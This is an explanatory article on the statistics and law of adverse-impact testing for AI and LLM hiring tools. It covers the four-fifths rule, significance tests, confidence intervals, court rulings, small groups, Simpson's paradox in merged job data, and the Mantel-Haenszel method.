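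The shuffled list therefore fails about 74% of the time, half of those times against B and half against A. The general form of this calculation is the hypergeometric distribution. If *k* places go at random to a pool of *n*ₐ people from A and *n*ᵦ from B, the chance that exactly *b* of them go to B is

P(*b*) = C(*n*ᵦ, *b*) × C(*n*ₐ, *k* − *b*) / C(*n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ, *k*)

With 500 applicants from each group and 100 places, the employer still selects 10% of the pool, but any split from 45–55 to 55–45 passes. The shuffled list fails about 25% of the time. With 5,000 from each group and 1,000 places, it fails about once in 4,600 shuffles.

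False alarms are common when the shortlist is short, even if the applicant pool is large. Suppose 2,404 applicants, half from each group, are listed in random order and a recruiter shortlists the first 24. A 13–11 split passes with a ratio of 0.85, but a 14–10 split fails with 0.71, so the list fails about 54% of the time. The false-alarm rate depends mainly on the number of people selected, which may be very small even when a recruiter uses an LLM to rank a large pool.

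Within a year of the rule's adoption, Greenberg's *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979) calculated, for a range of passing rates, how often the rule would find adverse impact when all groups had the same chance of passing, and how often it would find none when their chances differed. Both error rates were high in many situations, so the rule would miss many real cases of discrimination and flag a substantial share of neutral practices. Greenberg considered three groups as well as two, and for up to ten groups calculated how many applicants each would need for the lowest passing rate to be, on average, at least four-fifths of the highest. False alarms are more likely with more groups because the rule compares each group with the one that happened to do best.

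In a reply in the same journal, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979), Boardman assumed that the employer fixes the number of selections in advance and showed how to compute both errors exactly. That assumption suits a shortlist of fixed length, and the figures above use it.

In *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) later simulated two-stage hiring with more realistic applicant pools, drawing majority and minority applicants from populations with identical score distributions. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and selection ratios of 0.30 or 0.10, the rule wrongly indicated adverse impact 10% to 35% of the time. These false alarms were most common in pools of 200 to 400 applicants with fewer than 50 hires.

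If an employer selects 20 people at random from a pool of 200 that includes 24 minority applicants (12%), the minority can expect 2.4 places. If it gets two, the ratio of minority to majority selection rates is 0.81 and the employer passes. If it gets one, the ratio is 0.39 and the employer fails. The minority gets one place or none about 27% of the time, so the employer fails that often by chance alone.

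In a second study, Roth and colleagues gave the groups score differences of the size that employers see. An employer who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview would violate the rule in about 75% of cases. A low ratio can therefore come from chance, a real difference in scores or an unfair process, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. According to Roth and colleagues, the EEOC had put the rule into the Uniform Guidelines without formally analyzing or simulating how it would behave.

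### Testing one shortlist for chance

A significance test calculates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if group membership made no difference to selection. That frequency is the p-value, and by convention a gap is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes only that the ranking is unrelated to group, so it doesn't require the recruiter or the LLM to choose at random.

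Take the pool with 500 applicants from each group, and let the LLM's first 100 names include 60 from A and 40 from B.

| Group | Selected | Not selected | Applicants | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 440 | 500 | 12% |
| B | 40 | 460 | 500 | 8% |

The impact ratio for B is 0.67. The most common test, the two-proportion z-test, divides the difference between the rates by its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance would produce. If group made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's selection rate would be the overall rate, 100 / 1,000 or 0.10. The standard error is then

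√[0.10 × 0.90 × (1/500 + 1/500)] = 0.019

and *z* = (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.019 = 2.11. Chance produces a *z* of 1.96 or more, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. For 2.11 the p-value is 0.035, so the gap is significant. Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to each position in the pymetrics data.

The z-test treats the two counts as independent. That makes sense when everyone who scores above a pass mark of 70 goes forward, because the number who pass from A has no effect on the number who pass from B. But if the employer fixes the shortlist at 100 places, the count for A determines the count for B, and the hypergeometric distribution gives the exact chance of every split.

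Fisher's exact test uses that distribution directly, adding up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the one observed. Here those are 60–40, 61–39 and so on up to 100–0, and their mirror images. The total gives a p-value of 0.045, so the gap is still significant, but only just. At 59–41, the p-value would be 0.073.

Because the counts are whole people, Fisher's test can produce only certain p-values, so its false-alarm rate at the 5% threshold is usually below 5%, and much lower in small pools. With ten places and 50 applicants from each group, the least uneven split that reaches significance is 9–1, and a shuffled list produces a split at least that uneven only 1.6% of the time. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact*, reviewed an adjustment that counts only half the probability of the observed split.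 The adjusted test tends to detect more real differences while keeping the false-alarm rate near 5%. On the 60–40 shortlist it gives a p-value of 0.036, almost the same as the z-test's.

The choice of significance test may matter less than it seems. In 2008, Collins and Morris compared the z-test with alternatives designed for small samples. They concluded that continued use of the z-test was "reasonably well justified", according to a review of the statistical literature, *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023).

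Neither test tells an auditor how low the ranker's true ratio might be, meaning the ratio it would show over a very large number of similar applicants. Morris and Lobsenz proposed in 2000 that analysts estimate the impact ratio and put a confidence interval around it. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose errors are closer to a bell curve than those of the ratio itself. Here ln(0.667) is −0.405, and its standard error is

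√(1/40 − 1/500 + 1/60 − 1/500) = 0.194

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.786 and −0.025 on the log scale, which convert to an interval from 0.46 to 0.98 for the ratio. Intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio about 95% of the time.

The interval excludes 1, in agreement with both tests, but includes 0.8. This shortlist is therefore decent evidence that the ranking favors A, and much weaker evidence that the true ratio is below four-fifths. An auditor who kept seeing rates of 12% and 8% would need about 435 selections to rule out 0.8 as well. An employer or a plaintiff who quotes only the 0.67 leaves out this uncertainty.

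The 2023 review favors calculating the interval directly on the ratio, but recommends using the ratio's logarithm for samples of about 50 or fewer, where it found the direct method erratic. For the 60–40 shortlist, the direct method gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.92, which leads to the same conclusions.

### Significant but small

Large samples create the opposite problem, because even a small difference can be statistically significant. Suppose 10,000 people from each group apply, and an LLM screen passes 50% of A and 48% of B. The standard error is only 0.007, so *z* is 2.83 and the p-value is about 0.005. By that measure, the evidence against this screen is much stronger than the evidence against the 60–40 shortlist. Yet applicants from B are nearly as likely to pass as applicants from A, with an impact ratio of 0.96 and an interval from 0.93 to 0.99.

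The two results are compatible because *z* depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data. Selection rates of 12% and 8% always give an impact ratio of 0.67, but *z* is 0.67 with 50 applicants from each group, 2.11 with 500 and 21 with 50,000. If an auditor compares two rankers by their p-values, one may have the lower p-value only because it ranked more applicants.

The best argument for keeping the ratio is that it measures how much worse one group's chances are, which an applicant would want to know and a significance test doesn't measure. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023) chose the ratio for this reason in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, a study of models that predicted an employer's screening decisions. They pointed out that even minor differences become significant in samples as large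 as theirs, which had 2,501 applicants. With two groups of 1,250 and half of all applicants selected, a ratio of about 0.92 would be statistically significant.

The Uniform Guidelines refer to both statistical and practical significance but do not define practical significance. The Labor Department's contract compliance office later defined it in terms of whether a disparity reflects "meaningful harm to the disfavored group", as quoted by Ruland in *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance*.

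In 2020 the office set numerical thresholds for practical significance, which the review of fair housing statistics summarizes. Once a difference was statistically significant, the office was unlikely to find it practically significant if the impact ratio was 0.8 or higher, likely to do so between 0.7 and 0.8, and very likely below 0.7. On a second scale, which used the difference in selection rates, such a finding was unlikely at two percentage points or less, likely between two and five, and very likely above five. This scale was meant for low selection rates, where the ratio can fall below 0.8 even though very few applicants are affected.

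On the 60–40 shortlist the two scales roughly agree, since a ratio of 0.67 is in the top band and a gap of four points is in the middle one. They disagree on the shortlists that LLM rankings tend to produce. If a recruiter reads the résumés of 1% of A and 0.5% of B, the ratio is 0.5, about as bad as ratios get in practice, but the gap is only half a percentage point. The gap can't reach two points when the higher rate is below 2%, so every disparity on such a shortlist would count as negligible on the gap scale. That scale seems wrong for this purpose because, although few applicants lose a place at any one employer, those in B have half the chance of being seen, and the same may happen wherever they apply.

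### The cost of requiring both

One compromise is to report adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. Roth and colleagues recommend following a low ratio with a significance test, and in their simulations this greatly reduced false alarms in moderately sized samples. Bommasani and colleagues also required both conditions.

Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a p-value below 0.05 on Fisher's test ("Both" in the table) misses more real disparities than using the ratio alone. Suppose that a ranker favors A, that B's true impact ratio is 0.70, and that the two groups are the same size. Out of 100 places, A then gets about 59 on average and B about 41. The table compares this ranker with the shuffled list when 10% of the pool goes forward. For the biased ranker, the calculation weights each applicant from A by 1.49, the ratio of the two groups'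 odds of selection.

| Places | Applicants per group | Shuffled list fails: ratio alone | Shuffled list fails: both | Biased ranker caught: ratio alone | Biased ranker caught: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 74% | 1.6% | 61% | 3% |
| 100 | 500 | 25% | 4.5% | 76% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 99% | 99% |

With 100 places, adding the significance test cuts false alarms from 25% to 4.5%, but the combined test misses the biased ranker more than half the time. With ten places, neither method is much use. The ratio alone flags the biased ranker less often than it flags the shuffled list, and 17% of the time it indicates adverse impact against A, the wrong group. Requiring significance as well flags almost nothing. This supports the agencies' argument for preferring the ratio, but, as they recognized, a low ratio is hardly informative in so small a selection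 either.

In the middle row, the four-fifths rule adds nothing to the combined test, because even the mildest significant split, 60–40, has a ratio of 0.67, well below 0.8. When employers select 10% of two equal groups, significance is the harder condition to meet up to about 280 places, and the ratio is the harder one above that. An auditor would need about 225 places to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.70.

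Morris and Lobsenz also found that tests at the 0.05 level have little power to detect a real difference, whether they test the difference in rates or the ratio. They suggested accepting a higher p-value or testing in one direction only. A one-directional Fisher's test, which tests only for a shortage of B, would detect the biased ranker in the middle row 53% of the time instead of 45%. This modest gain requires the auditor to decide which group to worry about before seeing the list.

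Requiring significance also gives less protection against chance findings when someone runs many tests. Bommasani and colleagues compared Hispanic applicants with the most-selected group in 748 positions. Even if group made no difference in any position, about 37 of those comparisons would be significant at the 5% level, in one direction or the other. They found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants in 6.1% of the positions. The share fell to 0.8% after they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires smaller p-values to limit the expected share of false findings. For Black applicants, most of the findings remained after the correction, with the share falling from 17.6% to 10.6% of 772 positions.

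### What courts have made of the two measures

The Supreme Court adopted a statistical benchmark in 1977, a year before the agencies published the Uniform Guidelines. In a footnote to *Castaneda v. Partida*, a case about discrimination in jury selection, the Court wrote that a social scientist would doubt that the selection was random if the expected and actual numbers differed by more than "two or three standard deviations". It used the same benchmark for the hiring of teachers in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* later that year.

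The standard deviation here measures how much a count typically varies by chance. In the 1,000-applicant pool, a shuffled list gives B 50 of the 100 places on average, with a standard deviation of 4.75. B's 40 places are 10 below that average, or 2.11 standard deviations, the same figure as *z*. The "two or three" standard is imprecise, because two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.05 and three to about 0.003. The 60–40 shortlist meets the first threshold but not the second.

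Courts have had to decide how to treat a difference that is statistically significant when the impact ratio is above 0.8. Kayatta (2014) gave the fullest answer in *Jones v. City of Boston*, writing for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. The Boston police tested officers' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 on white ones. The plaintiffs, most of whom had lost their jobs, denied using cocaine and argued that the test gave false positives for hair types common among Black people.

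Each side could choose a measure that favored its case. In 2003, an average year, 1.1% of Black officers and 0.2% of white officers tested positive, a gap of about one percentage point but a roughly fivefold difference in risk. Over the eight years, the difference was more than seven standard deviations. But the impact ratio was 0.99, because nearly everyone passed.

The trial judge ruled for the city, relying on the four-fifths rule. He rejected the plaintiffs' use of failure rates because it "eludes the point of the Four-Fifths Rule", which compares selection rates (Califano and Kappelman, 2012). The First Circuit reversed his ruling, holding that plaintiffs who have shown a statistically significant disparity need not also show that it is practically significant.

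Kayatta acknowledged several arguments for requiring practical significance. If a million coin tosses come up 50.1% tails, the result is statistically significant, but the difference is only one extra tail per thousand tosses. Very small disparities are unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination, and an employer may struggle to find an alternative that reliably shrinks them. The Uniform Guidelines can also reasonably be read as requiring practical significance. But the court knew of no accepted way to measure it, and did not want judges and juries to decide by intuition which disparities were large enough.

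The court thought the four-fifths rule could not fill the gap because it gives perverse results. A department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers would pass if it fired 90 Black officers and no white ones, because 82% of Black officers and 100% of white officers would keep their jobs. It would fail if it gave raises to three Black officers and 12 white ones, because the rates would be 0.6% and 1%, although the harm would be far smaller. The rule also treats firing one of nine Black employees the same as firing 100 of 900, though only the second is good evidence of a pattern that will continue.

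The court thought that other parts of the law would filter out trivial cases. Small disparities reach significance only in large samples, which plaintiffs often lack. The employer can still defend the practice as job related, and the plaintiffs must then prove that an alternative would have a smaller effect, which is hard when the effect is already small. When the Boston case came back on appeal, the First Circuit said its 2014 ruling had settled only the first of these three issues.

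The same court had rejected the opposite argument in *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985), where the plaintiffs had a low ratio from a small sample. It called the four-fifths rule "not an accurate test of discriminatory impact". In the First Circuit, then, a plaintiff with a ratio below four-fifths must still show that the disparity is unlikely to be due to chance, and an employer can't defeat that showing by pointing to a ratio above four-fifths.

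Other courts have given more weight to the size of the disparity. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit considered a written examination that 50 of 64 Black candidates and 455 of 508 white candidates passed. The difference was 2.68 standard deviations, but the impact ratio was 0.87, and the court found no disparate impact because the disparity was "of limited magnitude". If two more Black candidates had passed, the difference would have been just under two standard deviations.

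Kayatta described the decisions of other circuits as "sparse and divided". DCI Consulting's *Jones et. al. v. Boston Police Department* cites *Bew v. City of Chicago* (2001) as an earlier decision similar to *Jones*. The Third and Ninth Circuits have criticized the four-fifths rule, and the Supreme Court described it in 1988 as no more than a rule of thumb for courts. The real disagreement is therefore over whether a plaintiff who shows a significant difference must also show that it is large, by whatever measure, rather than over the broader question of whether to apply the 80% line.

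The anomalies in *Jones* come mostly from procedures that nearly everyone passes, where the ratio hardly moves. An LLM that screens out the bottom 2% of applicants would raise the same problem. A recruiter who reads only the top 1% has the reverse problem, because the ratio then reacts sharply to small score gaps and to chance, so the significance test is needed as a check. A court that followed *Jones* would rely on the significance test in both situations. That seems right for the first step of a lawsuit, where the question is whether there is a disparity to explain. But it exposes an employer with millions of applications to claims over gaps that no applicant would notice. The court's answer is that the later steps will dispose of these claims, which may not reassure employers, given the cost of validation.

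### The agencies' remedies for small samples

The agencies knew that the ratio was unreliable in small selections, and they offered three ways to deal with it. One, which needs no statistics, is to check whether switching a single hire would reverse the result. *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation*, which the EEOC and its partner agencies (1979) published six months after the Uniform Guidelines, gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the rates would have been 18.75% for white applicants and 20% for Black applicants. When a single switch can reverse the result like this, the agencies generally consider it inappropriate to demand evidence of validity or take action.

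On a shortlist of ten with equal groups, a 6–4 split still counts as adverse impact under the agencies' wording of the check, because switching one person makes the groups level but does not put B ahead. Under a looser version, a split would not count if one switch raised the ratio to 0.8 or more. That clears 6–4 but not 7–3, and lowers the false alarm rate for the shuffled list from 74% to 32%. With 100 places, the rate falls only from 25% to 17%, because one switch changes the ratio less, while chance can still shift the split by several people.

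The other two remedies add data, either from a longer period or from other employers. According to the 1979 document, a lower rate that persists long enough to form a pattern would be adverse impact. How long that takes depends on the size of the gap. The employer in the example has a *z* of 0.51 after one round of hiring. If the same figures came up every year, *z* would not reach 1.96 until the fifteenth year.

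Few LLM rankers will stay the same for fifteen months. A vendor may replace the underlying model, and an employer may reword the prompt or change the job description. The older results then describe a different procedure. Rerunning the model on the same résumés does not make up for a small sample, because it adds no applicants.

An employer with too few applicants can also use the results of other employers who have used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". This was hard in 1978, when it meant finding another company with the same test and good records. It is easier with AI software, because one vendor may rank applicants for hundreds of employers and hold all the results. A business that hires three people a year could learn more from the vendor's records of ten thousand similar applicants than from its own. But "the same manner" has to include a similar cutoff, because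 a stricter one usually lowers the ratio.

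## How the applicant pool and the grouping of jobs change the result

The same LLM with the same cutoff can give different impact ratios at two employers because different people applied. The qualifications of each group's applicants can move the expected ratio from 1.00 to 0.70, while the number of applicants from each group has almost no effect on it. A small employer that relies on a vendor's results from other companies therefore needs those companies' applicants and cutoffs to be similar to its own.

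### How many people apply from each group

Suppose again that scores follow a bell curve, that group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's, and that the employer takes the top 10% of the whole pool. The last column of the table instead gives the share of shuffled lists, with no score gap, that fail the four-fifths rule against either group when there are 1,000 applicants for 100 places.

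| B's share of the pool | Selection rate for A | Selection rate for B | Expected impact ratio for B | Shuffled lists that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10.2% | 7.0% | 0.69 | 65% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 7.4% | 0.70 | 36% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 | 25% |
| 80% | 13.0% | 9.2% | 0.71 | 36% |

The expected ratio barely changes because each group's selection rate is a share of its own applicants. It rises slightly down the table only because a pool with more people from B has fewer high scorers, which lowers the cutoff a little, and a lower cutoff gives a higher ratio.

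The ratio varies more around that expected value when one group is small. When B is 5% of the pool, it has 50 applicants, and a shuffled list gives it five places on average. Four places produce a ratio of 0.79, which fails. Seven give B a selection rate so high that group A fails instead. The list passes only if B gets five or six. An employer in a region where few people belong to B will therefore see its ratio vary widely from year to year, even if nothing about the ranker or the applicants has changed.

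### Which people apply

Suppose an LLM shortlists everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. It selects 20 of 100 applicants from group A and 10 of 50 from group B, so both selection rates are 20% and the impact ratio is 1.00. The employer then advertises through community groups, and 50 more people from group B apply. Many of them lack experience, and four pass. Group B now has 14 people on the shortlist instead of 10, but its selection rate has fallen to 14% and its impact ratio to 0.70.

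The EEOC regulation's exception for special recruiting was written for this case. To rely on it, the employer would want to know which applicants came through the new channel. Here 20% of B's usual applicants and 8% of its new ones passed, which fits the employer's explanation.

The figures also fit a less innocent explanation, in which the newcomers went to community colleges and the LLM marks down résumés that don't name a well-known university. So the exception shouldn't be automatic. An employer with a good case could show that the newcomers lacked something the job plainly requires, such as a license.

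In the same example, an employer with a ratio of 0.70 can get back to 1.00 by dropping the advertisements, but four fewer people from B are then shortlisted. The agencies can find adverse impact where an employer's actions have discouraged one group from applying, but it isn't obvious that merely ending an outreach program would count.

If nobody from a group applies, an impact ratio can't be calculated for that group. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a public employment agency in Barcelona whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Her data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between 2017 and 2022. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labor force, but none appeared in the data. The Uniform Guidelines don't cover age, but the problem would be the same for a racial group. She found the gap by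 comparing the candidates with a labor force survey, a step that isn't required to calculate an impact ratio.

### Who counts as an applicant

The denominator of the selection rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. In their questions and answers, the EEOC and its partner agencies describe an applicant as someone who "has indicated an interest in being considered" for a job, and say that the precise meaning depends on how the employer recruits. They later proposed a stricter test for online recruitment. The employer would have to have acted to fill a particular position, and the person would have to have followed the employer's standard procedure and shown interest in that position. Someone who uses automated tools to find listings and send out résumés would not automatically be an applicant.

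Counting such people as applicants can change the result. In the earlier example, the employer selected 20 of 100 applicants from A and 14 of 100 from B. Suppose software also submits 100 untargeted résumés for people in A, and five of them pass. If the employer counts them, A's selection rate drops from 20% to 12.5%. B then has the higher rate, at 14%, and A's ratio to B is 0.89, which is above the 0.8 threshold. If the employer leaves them out of both the applicants and the selections, B's ratio to A is 0.70, which is below it.

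LLMs that search a database for candidates raise a harder problem, because the people they rank haven't applied for anything. Suppose a database holds 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and an LLM picks 140 from A and 60 from B for the recruiter to contact. Half of those contacted in each group reply, and the recruiter interviews 14 of the 70 from A and 6 of the 30 from B. Both interview rates are 20%, so the ratio among applicants is 1.00, even though the LLM picked 14% of A and 6% of B, a ratio of 0.43.

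The agencies anticipated this problem. Under their proposed answers, only people who reply are applicants, but the search criteria are still subject to disparate-impact analysis, with census or workforce figures replacing applicant counts. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so an audit limited to candidates would not cover the LLM's search.

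### A benchmark set by four people

Because the rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, a very small group can determine the ratios of all the others. In the department's "culture fit" example, the 168 applicants fall into 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. New York requires auditors to compare these combinations, but the federal agencies do not. Four of the applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, and three of them score above the median, so their rate of 75% ties with that of Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth man had traded places with a white man just above the median, the top rate would have been 100%, and all 13 other groups would have had ratios below 0.8.

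Ten of the 14 groups already have ratios below 0.8, with Asian women lowest at 0.33, but differences this large could easily arise even if the tool were unbiased. A chi-square test, which checks all the groups at once for any difference beyond chance, gives a p-value of about 0.53. With 14 groups averaging 12 people each, a random ordering would typically produce a highest rate near 75% and a lowest near 25%, as in the example. The department made up these numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, but they also illustrate its weakness, which is that small groups can fall well below 0.8 by chance.

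Significance tests do not fully solve this problem, because the rule's comparison group is whichever group has the highest selection rate in the results. With seven large groups of equal size and no real difference between them, the gap between the highest and lowest rates reaches 1.96 standard errors about 44% of the time, compared with 5% for two groups.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Seven groups form 21 pairs, any of which could turn out to be the highest and lowest, so the p-value must be below 0.0024 and the gap above about 3.04 standard errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less severe. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

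*p*ᵢ ≤ (*i* / *m*) × 0.05

where *i* is its place in the order. That result and all those before it count as findings. Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four are significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three survive, while Bonferroni's single limit of 0.01 leaves one.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether LLM agents discriminate, found an impact ratio below 0.8 in one of 34 combinations of model and task. In that combination, a hiring task with Anthropic's Sonnet, the selection rate was 64.6% for names associated with Black women and 50% for names associated with white men, a ratio of 0.774. A separate randomization test for the same combination remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so chance is not a very good explanation. However, the benchmark used only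 24 invented profiles, so it provides little evidence of how the model would treat a real applicant pool.

### Leaving out small groups

Regulators allow very small groups to be left out of the calculation. Under the federal questions and answers, employers need not calculate adverse impact for a group that makes up less than 2% of both the local labor force and the applicants. New York's auditors may exclude a category that makes up less than 2% of the data they are using. They can therefore leave out a group that the federal guidance would include, such as one that makes up 4% of the local labor force but only 1% of the applicants, even though its low number of applications may itself be worth investigating.

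The exclusion can change the result in the department's other example, a résumé screener with 2,571 applicants in its combined categories. The screener selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789, the only one in the example below 0.8. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Because the 17 women are 0.7% of the data, the auditor may leave them out, and then no ratio is below 0.8.

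That is a sensible outcome for 17 people, but a minimum count would be a better way than a percentage to decide whether a group is large enough to study. Two percent of 168 applicants is between three and four people, so the auditor must include the four men who nearly changed the result in the culture-fit example. Two percent of a vendor's 400,000 records is 8,000 people, so the auditor can exclude a group just under that size even though it is more than large enough for a reliable ratio. According to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), the categories auditors drop are often the ones most vulnerable to bias. The city does require the auditor to justify each exclusion and publish the group's numbers and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

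### What happens when jobs are merged

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), employers should keep records that show adverse impact "for each job" and check them at least once a year. An employer with few openings, or a vendor with hundreds of clients, will be tempted to combine data from different jobs instead, which can be badly misleading. In this example, an LLM ranks applicants for two jobs.

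| Job | Selected from A | Selected from B | Rate for A | Rate for B | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 180 of 400 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 for B |
| Finance | 80 of 400 | 14 of 100 | 20% | 14% | 0.70 for B |
| Both merged | 140 of 500 | 194 of 500 | 28% | 39% | 0.72 for A |

Group B is selected at a lower rate than group A in both jobs, yet the merged figures show adverse impact against A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most B applicants applied for the warehouse job, which selects about half of its applicants, while most A applicants applied for the finance job, which selects fewer than one in five.

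Merging jobs can also create a disparity that neither job has on its own. Suppose the employer selects 50% of each group's warehouse applicants and 10% of each group's finance applicants. If 400 of 500 people from A apply to the warehouse, 400 of 500 from B apply to finance, and the rest apply to the other job, the overall selection rates are 42% and 18%, a ratio of 0.43. The standard example is graduate admissions in 1973 at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

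Combining salary bands or years can hide disparities as much as combining job titles. In the Barcelona data, Galdón-Clavell found no statistically distinguishable difference between men and women overall, but women were shortlisted for mid-salary jobs at 0.786 times the rate of men. An auditor who divides data by salary, age and sector will find some low ratios by chance, but this one had a p-value below 0.001 and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 comparisons. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a five-year average would not represent the gap in either year.

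### The pymetrics data

The largest demonstration comes from pymetrics records covering 156 employers, which Bommasani and colleagues analyzed both merged and position by position. Pymetrics built its models by comparing how an employer's current staff in a role played its games with how other people played them. The models scored games rather than résumés, but merging jobs causes the same problem whatever the software scores.

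In the merged results, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between Black and white applicants, is 0.90. This is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, so the merged results look reassuring. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported merged results and found no difference that would call for scrutiny.

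Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, excluding those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. By the combined test, after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 47 of 883 (5.3%) against Asian applicants. The figures for Hispanic and white applicants were below 1%.

These positions drew a disproportionate number of applications. They received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Asian applicants sent 14.7% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups in those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

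When the researchers grouped similar jobs by broad occupation, the ratio stayed above 0.8 for every racial group except in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Part of the difference between the two analyses comes from the benchmark, which is the group with the highest recommendation rate. Averaged over positions, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, compared with 0.90 in the merged data. But the average for white applicants is also lower, at 0.96 rather than 1.00, because another group had the highest rate in some positions. Dividing 0.84 by 0.96 gives about 0.87, so as a rough guess, half of the drop from 0.90 reflects the changing benchmark and half reflects disparities that merging had hidden. The benchmark effect grows with finer groups. When the researchers split each race by sex, the average ratio was 0.91 for white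 women and 0.92 for white men, although the software recommended both at almost exactly the rate for white applicants as a whole. The changing benchmark is not enough to account for the 82 positions, because each also had to pass a corrected significance test.

According to the agencies' questions and answers, an employer who gives one test in the same way for a variety of jobs can assess the test's impact in the aggregate, but must still look for adverse impact job by job. A vendor might cite this allowance to defend merging results across jobs. That argument would suit a single typing test with a single pass mark. It fits pymetrics poorly, because pymetrics trained different models for different roles, and it fits an LLM not much better, because the prompt contains a different job description each time.

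New York's rule, by contrast, allows employers' records to be pooled. In the department's example, a vendor gives the auditor records from several employers, and the published table combines them. An employer that has used the tool may rely on such an audit as long as it contributed its own data. A company whose own ratio is 0.60 could therefore supply 1% of the records and publish a combined ratio of 0.95. According to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, published audits frequently merge employers that may be using the same tool in very different ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of the pymetrics study, illustrates the danger with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, two patterns that cancel out when averaged.

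### Combining jobs without merging them

An auditor who keeps every job separate is back to small numbers. The usual way out is a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for medical studies. It compares the groups within each job and only then adds up the comparisons. For job *j*, let *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ be the numbers selected from A and B, *A*ⱼ and *B*ⱼ the numbers who applied, and *N*ⱼ the total number of applicants. In the version for selection rates, the common impact ratio for B is

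R = Σ(*b*ⱼ*A*ⱼ / *N*ⱼ) / Σ(*a*ⱼ*B*ⱼ / *N*ⱼ)

For the warehouse and finance jobs in the table, the numerator is 180 × 100 / 500 + 14 × 400 / 500, or 47.2, and the denominator is 60 × 400 / 500 + 80 × 100 / 500, or 64. The common ratio is 0.74, between the two jobs' ratios of 0.75 and 0.70, and there is no longer a false result against A. In the other example, where the groups have equal selection rates within each job, the formula gives exactly 1.00.

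The accompanying significance test compares the number selected from B in each job with the number expected if group made no difference. With *m*ⱼ people selected in total for job *j*,

expected number Eⱼ = *B*ⱼ*m*ⱼ / *N*ⱼ

variance Vⱼ = *A*ⱼ*B*ⱼ*m*ⱼ(*N*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ) / [*N*ⱼ²(*N*ⱼ − 1)]

*z* = Σ(*b*ⱼ − Eⱼ) / √ΣVⱼ

B is 12 people short in the warehouse job and 4.8 short in finance. The variances are 20.0 and 12.2, so *z* for the two jobs combined is −16.8 / 5.68, or −2.96, with a p-value of about 0.003. The finance shortfall would not have been significant on its own.

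Combining results across jobs is the best remedy for an employer that fills many jobs a few people at a time. An auditor can conclude almost nothing from a 6–4 split in one shortlist of ten drawn from 50 applicants in each group. If twelve such jobs average 6–4 in favor of group A, the shortlists include 12 fewer people from group B in total than expected under equal selection rates, *z* is −2.30, and the p-value is about 0.02.

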